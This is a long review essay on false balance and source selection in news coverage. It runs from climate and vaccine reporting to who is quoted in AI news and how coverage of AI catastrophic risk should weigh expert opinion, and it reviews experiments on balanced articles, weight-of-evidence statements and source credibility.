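*Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists* (Petersen, Vincent and Westerling, 2019) compared 386 prominent contrarians with the 386 most-cited climate scientists across about 100,000 online articles. Contrarians appeared in 26,072 articles, 49% more than the 17,530 in which scientists appeared. News reports of this result could easily leave readers thinking that journalists prefer contrarians to scientists.

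That lead depends on which outlets and people are compared. In 30 mainstream outlets, the two groups were almost level, with 2,482 and 2,463 articles. Many of the contrarians were politicians or business people, and only 224 had published any research on the subject. When Petersen and colleagues compared those 224 with the 224 most-cited scientists, the contrarians' lead across all outlets shrank to about 5% (the paper gives it as 1%, but the article counts are 16,670 and 15,896). In the mainstream outlets, the scientists in this smaller comparison led by 38%.

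The two lists also measure different kinds of prominence. Contrarians were listed for speaking at contrarian conferences, leading a contrarian report or being covered by a website that tracks climate disinformation, while scientists were listed because other scientists cited them. Someone who seeks publicity will usually get more of it than someone who writes papers, so part of the gap comes from how the lists were compiled. An article also counts towards a contrarian's total even if the journalist wrote it to refute them.

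Even so, the study's 224 scientists had 7.6 times as many citations as its 224 contrarians but only 38% more mainstream coverage. A reader who judged scientific standing by how often a name appeared would greatly underestimate the difference between the two groups.

### The MMR vaccine, paracetamol and the BBC

British coverage of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine is one of the few cases where researchers also asked the public what it thought the evidence showed. Ian Hargreaves, Justin Lewis and Tammy Speers of Cardiff University studied media coverage and public opinion during the controversy in 2002 for *Towards a Better Map* (2003). Of the people surveyed, 53% thought that the evidence for and against a link with autism was equally strong, because both sides had received equal coverage. Only 23% knew that most of the evidence favoured the vaccine.

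These survey answers are more useful here than the fall in vaccination that Grimes blames on the coverage, because they concern what people thought about expert opinion and the evidence. They fit the idea that people take equal airtime to mean equal evidence. But the survey couldn't rule out other sources of the same belief, such as conversations with worried parents.

On 22 September 2025 the US government itself announced that it would change the label on paracetamol (Tylenol) to warn of a possible link between its use in pregnancy and autism. Ben Saad, Barki and colleagues (2026), in *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, argue that the episode repeated the failures of the MMR controversy, including false balance in the media.

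The evidence against a causal link between paracetamol in pregnancy and autism is fairly strong. Researchers in Sweden followed almost 2.5 million children and found autism in 1.42% of those whose mothers had taken the drug while pregnant and 1.33% of the others. When they compared siblings, who share a mother and many genes, the difference disappeared. A Japanese study of more than 200,000 children had the same result. A report that gave the White House and the medical profession equal weight on causation would therefore have misled readers.

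Ben Saad and colleagues do not establish whether journalists actually wrote such reports. Their 78 sources are medical studies, official statements and earlier writing on communication and ethics, with no sample of news articles about the announcement. Their charge of false balance is plausible, but they do not support it with a count like Boykoff and Boykoff's.

The paracetamol case would also be harder to code. The MMR scare began with one doctor's paper, which reporters could have given less space, but they could hardly ignore a government announcement about paracetamol. The White House called its document "FACT: Evidence Suggests Link between Acetaminophen, Autism", while the Food and Drug Administration stated on the same day that nobody had established a causal relationship. A coder who recorded both as "government source" would put two different positions in one category. Studies of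 AI news likewise group different positions under "industry".

The BBC changed its approach after criticism of this kind. In a 2011 review for the BBC Trust, then the broadcaster's governing body, the geneticist Steve Jones found that BBC journalists sometimes applied the impartiality rules too rigidly and gave marginal opinions undue attention. In September 2018 the BBC sent its staff guidance on climate change, which the website Carbon Brief published. In it, the BBC admitted that it got its coverage wrong too often and told journalists they did not need to include someone who denies climate change to be impartial.

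The BBC's 2018 guidance still allowed contrarians in debates about how fast and how severely the climate will change, and about which policies to adopt. This is close to the distinction between findings and forecasts. Under the same principle, BBC journalists covering AI could drop a guest who denied that today's chatbots make mistakes, but would still need a range of views on whether future systems will escape human control.

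### Who speaks in AI news

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen and Nielsen, 2018) was the first well-known count of sources in AI coverage. It covered eight months of reporting in six mainstream UK outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements or initiatives, and 12% mentioned Elon Musk, according to the Reuters Institute news release *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*.

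According to the release, 33% of articles were also based on industry sources. In a follow-up from the same institute, 33% is industry's share of the individual sources, and academics make up 17%. These are different measurements, as the example of the chief executive in ten articles shows. The follow-up is more likely to be right, because the release itself reports nearly twice as many industry sources as academic ones, which matches 33% and 17%.

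The follow-up, the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (2019), searched 114 major news outlets for the names of the 150 most-cited AI scholars in Britain and the 150 most-cited in the United States. The 16% of scholars with ties to industry received 65% of the mentions but only 18% of the academic citations. In each country, ten scholars accounted for at least 70% of mentions, while more than half of the scholars had none.

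Company publicity departments may have caused this pattern, but companies were also hiring the best-known academics, so the academics' fame may have led to their industry jobs. Journalists interviewed for the study gave simpler explanations. They return to people who answer quickly and speak well, and some reuse quotations from other outlets. One interview can therefore lead to many mentions of an opinion, even if no more experts hold it.

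Both studies predate ChatGPT and describe a much smaller subject. Hanna Barakat audited the New York Times's AI coverage from January to March 2024 and reports in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. Barakat's summary, *Selective Perspectives*, puts civil society organisations at 6% and lists Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as the individuals the newspaper frequently covered.

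Barakat also noticed that the newspaper tended to call people from industry "AI experts", while one article called a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, an "outside expert". The word "outside" may suggest to readers that real expertise is found in companies. But Barakat doesn't report how often each label appeared or how well coders agreed.

The 67% is also weaker evidence about the newspaper's choice of experts than it seems, because some of the people quoted were the subject of the story. For example, one article Barakat discusses reports that a court dismissed a lawsuit by Musk's company X, and a reporter could hardly cover that without mentioning X. A fairer test of whom a newspaper treats as an expert would leave out people who appear because the news is about them.

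The newest figures come from CARMA, a company that measures media coverage for communications departments. Sanchis (2026), in *Perceptions of AI*, analysed 6,006 articles from 500 outlets around the world, all from January to June 2026. Chief executives made up 30% of the leading commentators and other senior executives 25%, followed by regulators with 22% and academics with 14%. (Elsewhere in the report, Sanchis gives chief executives "almost half".)

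Industry's share was 33% in one study, 67% in another and 55% in a third. The studies cover different outlets and count different things, so these figures can't be read as a trend. In all three, people from industry outnumber academics by a wide margin.

The effect on tone is clearest in *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), which analysed 208 articles from the New York Times, Washington Post and Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. The study recorded whether the people cited had a stake in the AI product under discussion. A university researcher describing their own system counted as having a stake.

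| People cited in the article | Articles | Mainly about benefits | Mainly about costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

Some developers probably talk reporters into favourable coverage, but the choice of story could explain much of the difference. A journalist writing about a useful new product will call its maker, and one writing about a wrongful arrest will call a lawyer. Vicsek and colleagues also found that 38% of New York Times articles whose only sources had a stake in the subject still focused on drawbacks, because the journalists added their own criticism. The figure for the Wall Street Journal was 7%.

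### How much of the coverage is about catastrophe

Most of these sources did not discuss catastrophe. Vicsek and colleagues found the idea that AI threatens human existence in only a few of their 208 articles. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, and journalists who used them tended to criticise them as unrealistic. More than half of the articles discussed the shortcomings of AI, such as systems that worked less well than promised.

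ChatGPT appeared a few months later, and coverage grew greatly. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) examined English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They grouped the harms described in 16,312 articles into six categories, and existential risk ranked fifth, ahead of only environmental risk.

The same team's *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* compares news coverage in six countries, using categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository. Among articles that described at least one harm, 20% in the US and 21% in Israel, the highest share, mentioned the category "AI safety, failures and limitations". That category includes both an AI system that could annihilate humankind and a chatbot whose safeguards break easily, so these figures don't measure coverage of catastrophe alone.

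Within that category, the harm in the examples from right-leaning US outlets was often extinction or a loss of control over civilisation, while in those from left-leaning outlets it was more often unreliable software. Readers of the two groups of outlets could therefore form different ideas of what experts fear when they warn about AI safety. The researchers illustrate this contrast with quotations but give no counts, and only about 6% of the US articles came from outlets rated as right-leaning.

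They could retrieve only 31,252 of the 178,172 articles they had identified, mainly because of paywalls and missing pages. If paywalled newspapers quote more specialists or write about catastrophe more often, the results would not show it.

In the first half of 2026, "AI as an existential threat" was still not among the four most common of the recurring AI stories that Sanchis tracked. Those four were productivity, the need for guardrails, AI as a trusted partner and the arms race between countries. Loss of human oversight had been the leading risk in the coverage of 2025, but cybercrime, misinformation, autonomous weapons and surveillance overtook it. All of this coverage came before the extinction warnings of September 2026.

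João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen read AI coverage from June 2020 to September 2023 in the New York Times, the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo. They found that the articles treated AI's arrival as unavoidable and its consequences as uncertain, rather than simply hyping it, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*. This suggests that the dispute over exaggeration overlooks part of how journalists cover AI.

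Comparisons with nuclear weapons were common in all three newspapers, so the coverage did include fear of catastrophe. Magalhães argues that the tone of inevitability serves large technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people who want to resist the technology. On this view, a report could quote alarmed and unworried experts in the right proportion and still mislead readers if all the experts assumed that someone would build the technology anyway. The tone of inevitability is an interpretation of the articles' language, and it would be useful to know how many articles have it.

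### Famous people, employees and companies

"Industry source" covers at least three kinds of speaker. One is a famous individual such as Musk, whose opinion makes news on any subject. Another is an employee speaking personally, like Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic with a warning. The third is the company itself, whose lawyers and press office usually review its statements.

Quotes from different kinds of speakers are evidence of different things. A hundred articles repeating Musk's opinion still give readers only one person's opinion. A researcher who speaks without their employer's permission may reveal what colleagues think, though people who do this are probably more worried or more dissatisfied than those who stay quiet. A company statement shows what the company wants the public to believe, which may be quite different from what its researchers believe.

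The categories overlap. Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, are famous and also speak for their companies. Musk, Altman and Amodei accounted for 75% of the coverage of the ten most visible technology executives in Sanchis's ranking. Articles with chief executives were the most positive, but Sanchis also notes that Amodei warned of catastrophic risks. The label "CEO" alone therefore doesn't show whether a quotation was meant to reassure or alarm readers.

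Critics disagree about which of these is the industry's real message. Hashim complains that reporters rely on company reassurances. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues instead that AI companies talk up possible future dangers to escape regulation, whereas tobacco companies sowed doubt about existing ones. Barakat's 67% is consistent with both accounts.

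Vicsek and colleagues partly separated these speakers by giving former employees their own category. Of the articles citing a former employee, 56% were mainly about costs, compared with 30% of those citing someone currently associated with a company. Only 32 articles cited a former employee, and some articles belong to both groups. Journalists also tend to look for former employees when reporting a dispute, as with Timnit Gebru, whom Google fired from its ethical AI team. Still, the gap is large enough to show that a single "industry" category would hide a difference between articles citing current and former employees.

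No published study of catastrophic risk coverage appears to code famous individuals, employees speaking personally and company statements separately. The closest in subject is Horvathova's master's thesis at the London School of Economics, which examines how British news media portray AI as an existential risk and who promotes that idea. It analyses the language and power relations in a selection of articles but does not count sources.

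### The two charges

The broad version of the exaggeration charge is that coverage of extinction crowds out the other problems with AI. The counts are evidence against this, at least until mid-2026, because the typical article about AI was about something else. Existential risk was rare in the three American newspapers before ChatGPT, ranked near the bottom of the list in 27 countries afterwards, and was not one of the main stories of early 2026. It may well have dominated particular weeks or outlets, and a few prominent articles can make more of an impression than hundreds of routine ones.

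The evidence better supports the narrower complaint that a few powerful voices lead the debate. The 2019 study found mentions heavily concentrated on a few scholars, and the 2026 ranking of executives shows the same pattern. But neither study isolated articles about catastrophe, so they cannot show that these people made experts look more worried than they are.

The best evidence that journalists played down the risk comes from 2021 and 2022. The newspapers studied by Vicsek and colleagues barely mentioned a threat to humanity, but 48% of the researchers in the 2022 AI Impacts survey gave an extremely bad long-run outcome at least a 10% chance. Readers of those newspapers would have had little reason to suspect that so many researchers saw such a risk. The sparse coverage fits Hashim's description of journalists who roll their eyes at artificial general intelligence.

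An article can leave out extinction risk without misreporting it, though. Nine in ten of those articles were mainly about the present, and a story about hospital software need not mention extinction. The London survey also gives a reason for a small share of coverage, since only about 3% of its respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry. But how much space the subject deserves is an editorial judgement that a survey of researchers cannot settle.

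A proper test would use only articles that discuss catastrophic risk and record what each quoted AI researcher says about one specific claim, such as that there is at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers put the chance at 10% or more, depending on the question. If journalists quoted a hundred different researchers, finding that eighty held that view would strongly support the charge of exaggeration, while finding that only fifteen did would strongly support the opposite charge. In practice, many of the hundred would probably not give a number, and the coders would have to record their view as unknown.

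## Experiments on balanced reports when expert opinion is lopsided

Researchers have run experiments on what readers of a balanced report conclude about the views of other experts in the field. Most of these experiments concern vaccines or climate change, where experts largely agree, so a balanced report can mislead.

### What readers conclude from a balanced article

In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, Dixon and Clarke (2013) gave each of 327 people one of four articles. The first contained claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, the second only claims against a link, the third only claims for it, and the fourth was about something else. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and more likely to believe that medical experts were divided.

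The belief that experts were divided also statistically accounted for the link between reading the balanced article and feeling less certain. This fits the idea that news reports change what readers think experts believe, which then changes what readers believe themselves. But Dixon and Clarke randomised only the articles, so some readers may have become unsure about vaccines first and then assumed that doctors were unsure too.

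The same researchers ran a similar experiment with 320 undergraduates, described in *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2012). Again, readers of the balanced article thought experts were less certain. They also said they were less likely to vaccinate their future children, though students' stated intentions are a weak guide to what parents do.

*Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) tested a balanced article about climate change on 714 Americans, chosen to match the population in age, gender and income. The article first presented scientists whose research supports human-caused warming, then scientists who reject it. Before the article, some participants read a warning about how the tobacco industry had staged a fake debate to hide how much scientists agreed, and others read that 97% of climate scientists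 agree that humans are causing global warming. All participants then estimated the percentage of climate scientists who agree that humans are causing global warming.

| What participants read | Average estimate of scientists' agreement |
|---|---|
| No article | 68.9% |
| Balanced article | 63.5% |
| Warning, then balanced article | 70.0% |
| 97% statement, then balanced article | 86.1% |
| 97% statement and warning, then balanced article | 83.9% |

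On its own, the balanced article lowered the estimate by 5.4 percentage points. This is a small effect, about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much individual answers vary). With groups of about 140 people, the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 10 points. For comparison, Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch planned the first experiment in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (2020) expecting an effect of about a third of a standard deviation, based on earlier research into false balance.

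People who read no article already underestimated agreement among scientists by 28 points, so one balanced article added fairly little to an existing error. Years of such articles may have helped cause that error, but an experiment with a single article cannot show this. The article also had no statistically significant effect on whether participants accepted human-caused warming, trusted climate scientists or supported climate policies.

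The comparison group in the experiment by Cook and colleagues read nothing, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of balance from the effect of reading any article that quotes a dissenting scientist. Dixon and Clarke avoided this problem. Imundo and Rapp (2021) examined it in three experiments on climate change. Reading a contrarian view lowered perceived consensus whether or not a mainstream view accompanied it, and the contrarian's expertise made no difference. Some of the harm that critics attribute to balance may therefore come from reading the contrarian view at all.

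Not every experiment finds an effect. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, collected 68 experiments with 38,947 participants and sorted them by the kind of uncertainty participants read about. Most of the negative effects came from experiments that portrayed experts or evidence as conflicting. Gustafson and Rice write that this kind of uncertainty never had a positive effect, although their table lists an apparent exception, a 2006 experiment on electromagnetic fields. Many of the experiments were small, and the effects varied by topic. In an earlier experiment by Gustafson and Rice, disagreement had some negative effects for climate change but none for the labelling of genetically modified food or the hazards of machinery.

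In the review, "negative" means any fall in a message's credibility, in people's belief in it or in their willingness to follow its advice. Such a fall takes people further from the truth when the message is that vaccines don't cause autism, but it could make their beliefs more accurate when the message makes a contested forecast sound settled.

### How much should two quotations matter?

A reader who lowers their estimate after a balanced article is not necessarily being foolish. Suppose someone has no idea what share of experts agree with a claim, and considers every share from 0% to 100% equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If this person then hears from experts picked at random, their best estimate of the share who agree is:

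(number of experts heard who agree + 1) ÷ (number of experts heard + 2)

| What the reader has heard | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One expert on each side | 2 ÷ 4 | 50% |
| 85 of 100 experts agree | 86 ÷ 102 | 84.3% |
| 85 of 100 agree, then one more expert on each side | 87 ÷ 104 | 83.7% |

A reader who hears from one randomly chosen expert on each side, and knows nothing else, is right to estimate that half of experts agree. If the reader already knows that 85 of 100 experts agree, two more opinions should barely change the estimate.

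Reporters do not pick experts at random, though. If a reporter always quotes one expert from each side, the quotations will look the same whether experts are split 50–50 or 97–3. A reader who understands this should conclude from them only that each side has at least one expert.

The participants in the climate experiment were somewhere between these two readers. Hearing from one random expert on each side would move an estimate from 68.9% to 63.5% if the earlier belief rested on only about five expert opinions, because (0.689 × 5 + 1) ÷ (5 + 2) is 63.5%. This is a rough illustration, since the article featured more than two scientists and the figures are averages over people with very different views. But it suggests that many people base their beliefs about scientific agreement on little evidence, so a new quotation can easily shift them.

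### When readers can see the count

In Koehler's (2016) *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, 393 American participants each saw one statement about economics and the percentages of a University of Chicago panel of economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. About half also read a comment from one economist on each side.

Most of the economists agreed on two of the four statements. For example, 86% agreed and 4% disagreed that consumers benefit when taxis can charge more at busy times. That 86% is close to the benchmark of 85 in 100. The panel was divided on the other two statements. For instance, 38% agreed and 36% disagreed that a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs.

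Both comments came from economists already counted in the percentages, and Koehler told participants how the comments had been chosen, so the comments should not have changed anyone's estimate. But on the statements with strong agreement, people who read the comments perceived clearly less agreement than people who saw only the percentages. On the divided statements, the comments made little difference. This difference between the two kinds of statements accounted for about 3% of the variation in answers that other factors in the analysis did not explain.

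Even weak dissent seems to have had an effect. The economist quoted against the taxi statement conceded, "This is probably a good policy, but some people will lose."

Koehler measured perceived agreement with three questions. The first asked for a rating from "very little agreement" to "a lot of agreement". The second asked for the chance that two economists picked at random would share an opinion, which is about 75% for the taxi statement. The third asked how many of 20 additional economists would agree, and is the closest of the three to the benchmark. On the first two questions, the comments reduced the perceived difference in agreement between statements economists agreed on and statements that divided them. The reduction on the third question was not statistically significant.

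That result does not rule out an effect of the comments on the last question. But participants could answer that question by scaling down the percentage they were shown, while judging whether there was "a lot of agreement" was more open to influence from the comments. Readers may be able to repeat the right number and still feel that the experts disagree.

Koehler's three experiments with film reviews had similar results. Participants saw how many critics had liked or disliked each of ten unnamed films, and estimated its overall score out of 100. Some also read extracts from the most positive and most negative reviews. The extracts made people worse at telling acclaimed films from mediocre ones, by 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations in the three experiments. The effect was largest when Koehler made participants rate each extract, which ensured that they read it.

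Reading the extracts lowered participants' estimated scores for the acclaimed films only slightly, by between 2 and 5 points on average. But when Koehler asked participants in the third experiment how much the critics had agreed across all ten films, those who had read the opposing extracts rated agreement more than a standard deviation lower than those who had seen only the counts.

Koehler excluded people whose ratings barely separated the acclaimed films from the mediocre ones. This probably removed some of the people the extracts had confused most, so the real effect on the scores may be a little larger than reported.

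Participants in the economics experiment also rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether the experts agreed enough to guide government policy. On the statements with strong agreement, people who had read the comments were less likely to think so. The order of the comments also affected the average answer, which was 3.25 when the economist who agreed with the statement came first and 2.87 when the dissenter did.

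Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance* described Koehler's results imprecisely. It reported that people who read the experts' opinions were "about one-third less likely to believe there was consensus", but Koehler's paper gives average ratings, which don't show how many people believed there was consensus.

### Why quotations outweigh numbers

Koehler's experiments show that quotations distort readers' sense of how much experts agree, but they don't show exactly how. One likely reason is that readers treat the people quoted as a sample of the field and fail to allow for how the reporter picked them. In a 1980 experiment that Koehler describes, people watched an interview with a sadistic prison guard. Even those who knew he had been chosen for being unusually cruel generalised from him to other guards.

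Individual cases also tend to influence people's judgements more than statistics do. Readers judge how common something is from the examples in a report, even when the report also gives the true figure, an effect communication researchers call exemplification. A comment from an economist gives readers an argument and a person to picture, which a figure of 86% does not.

A pair of opposing quotations may also lead readers to see the field as two camps. People asked to divide something between two categories tend to split it too evenly, so a reader who has seen a figure of 86% would give an estimate closer to 50%.

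Conflict may also make people less confident in general. In earlier research, Koehler and colleagues found that people who read arguments from both sides of a legal case made more accurate predictions than people who read only one side, but were less confident in them. If expert disagreement has the same effect, readers may become unsure about everything the experts say, even where the experts agree.

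These explanations are compatible, and Koehler expects that several apply. A fourth explanation is that any uninformative comments would dilute the effect of the numbers. Koehler considers this less likely, because participants who read two typical film reviews lost less accuracy than those who read two opposing ones. But this evidence is weak, because in both experiments that included the typical reviews, the results for that group fell between those of the other two groups and did not differ significantly from either.

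Readers can also mistake one opinion for several. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) report four experiments comparing a true consensus, in which several reports draw on independent sources, with a false one, in which they all draw on the same source. Participants were equally confident in both, even right after saying that a true consensus is more believable, so people evidently know the principle but don't apply it.

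Under the benchmark, a reader with no prior view who hears the same expert in three articles should estimate that 67% of experts share that expert's view (2 ÷ 3). A reader who mistakes the three appearances for three experts would estimate 80% (4 ÷ 5).

Rapp suggests in Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change makes it harder to* (2022) that people may also give weight to a false claim simply because they have heard it before, since they tend to believe what they can easily recall. This explanation comes from Rapp's other research, and the three climate experiments did not test it.

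If these accounts are right, distrust does not explain all of the gap between public and expert opinion. In *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think* (2016), Koehler, of the University of Waterloo, argues that people may be willing to defer to experts but unable to tell where most of them stand.

### Giving the weight of the evidence

The usual remedy is a weight-of-evidence statement, a line in which the reporter says which view most experts hold or most of the evidence supports. The reporter can still quote both sides. The American broadcaster NPR, for instance, tells reporters in its ethics handbook to acknowledge when the evidence in a dispute weighs heavily on one side.

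Perceived consensus did not fall among participants in Imundo and Rapp's experiments who read a statement of the expert consensus after the contrarian arguments, and it rose on some measures. In Cook and colleagues' experiment, people who first read about the 97% agreement among climate scientists gave much higher estimates of the consensus than people who read no article. These results seem to conflict with Koehler's finding that quotations distort perceived agreement even when readers have exact figures.

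The difference comes mostly from what each experiment compared. Everyone in Koehler's experiments saw the figures, so the results show how much quotations distort readers' understanding when they have the figures, but not how much the figures helped. Cook and colleagues had no group that read the 97% statement without the balanced article, so they cannot show how much the article reduced the statement's benefit. A weight-of-evidence statement can leave readers much better informed even if quotations remove part of that benefit.

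Vague statements seem to work less well. In research by Kortenkamp and Basten, cited by Koehler, describing a dissenter as "one of the few who disagrees" did not fully remove the effect of balance. Adding an example can make a statement more effective. In a study by Dixon and colleagues, figures on scientific agreement about vaccines did more to offset a balanced article's effect on personal beliefs when they appeared with a photograph of scientists who held the majority view. Exemplification would predict this, since the photograph shows readers specific members of the majority.

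A weight-of-evidence statement can lose nearly all its effect when an opposing message attacks it directly. In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2017) showed some of their 2,167 American participants a pie chart of the 97% agreement, which raised the average estimate of agreement from 71% to 90%. Other participants saw the chart and then a petition rejecting the idea of catastrophic warming, which more than 31,000 American scientists were said to have signed. Their average estimate stayed almost unchanged, at about 73%.

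The petition gave a large number of signatories but not the number of people eligible to sign. Cook and colleagues point out that anyone with a bachelor's degree in science was eligible, and that the signatories were only about 0.3% of Americans who had earned one since 1970. The petition may have cancelled the effect of the chart because it gave its own count of scientists who disagree, whereas a balanced article only implies that scientists disagree.

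Another possible remedy is to quote more people from the majority. If readers treat speakers as random draws, they should estimate 50% agreement from three advocates and three opponents, and 75% from five advocates and one opponent. Schmid and colleagues tried both line-ups in three laboratory experiments with 887 people, mostly German students. Participants watched a mock television discussion about vaccination against a fictitious disease. In the first two experiments only one person on each side spoke, and in the third everyone did.

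Having advocates outnumber vaccine deniers did not reliably protect participants' attitudes or their intention to get vaccinated. In the first experiment, it seemed to help when an advocate answered the denier, but this effect disappeared in the two larger experiments. About four in five participants in those experiments remembered exactly how many advocates had taken part, so inattention is not the main explanation.

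However, Schmid and colleagues did not ask participants what share of experts supported vaccination. Participants may well have noticed that most experts did and still worried about what the denier said. In the third experiment, the researchers also divided the same arguments among more speakers, so the larger side had more people but no additional arguments. Having an advocate answer the denier's claims helped much more than adding speakers who made no new arguments, which suggests that the arguments influenced the audience more than the number of speakers.

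### Warning readers beforehand

Journalists or teachers can also warn people about false balance before they encounter it. In the climate experiment, the tobacco warning brought the average estimate back to 70.0%, about the same as for people who read no article. It slightly lowered trust in contrarian scientists without reducing trust in climate scientists. But the 97% statement raised estimates much more, and adding the warning to it gave no further benefit.

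In their second and third experiments, Schmid and colleagues tested a warning that explained false balance and mentioned that the audience might encounter it, without saying whether the coming discussion was an example. People who read the warning lost less of their intention to vaccinate and their confidence in the vaccine. The benefit for their general attitude to vaccination was statistically significant only in the second experiment.

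The warning accounted for about 4% of the otherwise unexplained variation in intention in the second experiment and 2% in the third, compared with 8% and 13% for an advocate's rebuttal. A warning is useful mainly because it is easy to add and works even if nobody on the programme manages to answer the denier.

van der Linden and colleagues found that warnings preserved part of the effect of their pie chart against the petition. A short warning about politically motivated groups kept about a third of the gain. A longer one kept about two thirds by adding facts about the petition, including that its signatories supposedly included Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls. Both warnings also repeated that climate scientists almost all agree, so some of the benefit may have come from hearing the consensus message twice.

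### What carries over to AI

The evidence closest to the case of AI risk comes from the statements that divided the economists in Koehler's experiment. For those statements, reading a comment from each side hardly changed how much agreement readers perceived among the economists, because the comments reflected a real division.

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. Suppose a reader with no prior view sees an article that quotes two AI researchers, and treats them as random draws:

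| Researchers quoted | Reader's estimate of the share who say 10% or more | Compared with the survey |
|---|---|---|
| One who says 10% or more, one who says less | 50% | Close, or up to 12 points too high |
| Two who say 10% or more | 75% | 24 to 37 points too high |
| Two who say less | 25% | 13 to 26 points too low |

On this claim, the balanced pair is the most accurate of the three, and quoting two famous alarmed researchers and no sceptic distorts expert opinion more. Koehler's third film experiment offers some evidence that real readers make this kind of mistake. Participants who read two similar, moderate extracts about each film perceived more agreement among the critics than participants who saw only the counts, although critics were divided on half of the films. The experiment was about films, not dangers, but it shows that leaving out disagreement can increase perceived agreement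 even when readers have the true figures.

Whether balance misleads depends on the exact claim. Suppose an article pairs a researcher who calls extinction the most worrying thing about AI with one who names something else. A reader who assumes the pair reflects the field would estimate that half of researchers share the first view, although only about 3% of the University College London respondents did. The same two researchers could still accurately represent how the field judges the probability of catastrophe, even while badly misrepresenting its priorities.

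A balanced report can also pair two extreme views, as a debate between Roman Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun would. Participants who read the most positive and most negative film reviews came away with a strong impression of disagreement. Viewers of such a debate might similarly conclude that researchers are either certain of doom or dismissive of it.

Readers of AI coverage are particularly at risk of mistaking one opinion for several, because reporters return to the same few people. Reporters could reduce this risk by saying when they are repeating an old interview or when several people are citing the same survey.

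A weight-of-evidence statement for AI risk would have to describe a spread of opinion, since there is no 97% consensus to report. A reporter could give the median estimate from the AI Impacts survey and the share of researchers who put the chance at 10% or more. Gustafson and Rice found that giving uncertainty as a numerical range or a probability had only positive or neutral effects, but those numbers mostly described the uncertainty of a measurement or forecast. Reporting a spread of expert opinion also tells readers that experts disagree, and disagreement was the kind of uncertainty that had the worst effects, so readers could react well or badly.

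General warnings about false balance look less suitable for debates about the probability of AI catastrophe. They help when one side has nearly all the expertise, because they lead people to discount the other side. In a debate about catastrophe, the same warning could lead viewers to discount researchers who represent about half the field. Viewers would also have to guess which guest the warning was about, and many would presumably choose the one they already disagreed with.

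Koehler chose economic issues that few participants were likely to feel strongly about, and does not claim to know how people would react to less familiar subjects. They might pay more attention to credentials and discount a lone dissenter, or they might take any sign of disagreement as proof that nobody knows. Either reaction is plausible for AI, which many people follow only through headlines.

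Even readers who understand that experts are divided may misjudge the danger. According to Northwestern University, Rapp thinks that people who see two apparently equal sides tend to choose the more comforting one. If one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and another puts it at zero, a reader who gives them equal weight should arrive at 10%, but if Rapp is right, some readers will settle on zero.

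## Experiments on who delivers the message

Researchers can test the effect of an authority cue by giving everyone the same text and changing only the name attached to it. Psychologists were already running such experiments in the 1930s, so most of the evidence concerns topics other than AI.

### Expertise and bias

People judge a source on its expertise and its bias. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) define a source's expertise as how closely people think its reports track what later checks show. Bias is how far, and in which direction, people expect those reports to differ from the truth on average. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high tracks weight perfectly but is biased, and anyone who knows this can subtract the two kilograms.

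Someone who works at an AI company may know its systems better than any outsider, but may also have a salary and shares that depend on the company's success. Readers can correct for this bias only if they know its direction. The direction is obvious for a drug company, which wants its drug to look effective. An AI company could gain from making its technology sound either dangerously powerful or safe, so two readers who distrust it equally could correct its statements in opposite directions.

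Many readers won't attempt a correction. Chaiken (1980) studied the simple rules, such as trusting experts, that people use instead of examining arguments in detail. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) describes two leading theories of persuasion. In both, people rely most on a speaker's credibility when they lack the ability or motivation to think about the message, as people skimming headlines about extinction often do.

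### How long the source matters

For *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale history students a booklet of four articles on current controversies, each with its source named at the end. One article discussed whether anyone could yet build a workable atomic submarine. Some students' booklets attributed it to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class had rated trustworthy, and others attributed the same text to the Soviet newspaper Pravda, which only 1% trusted. The students gave their opinions five days before reading the booklet, immediately afterwards and four weeks later.

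Hovland and Weiss counted how often students moved towards an article's conclusion and subtracted how often they moved away from it:

| Source of the article | Net change immediately | Net change after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 23.0% | 12.3% |
| Distrusted | 6.6% | 14.0% |

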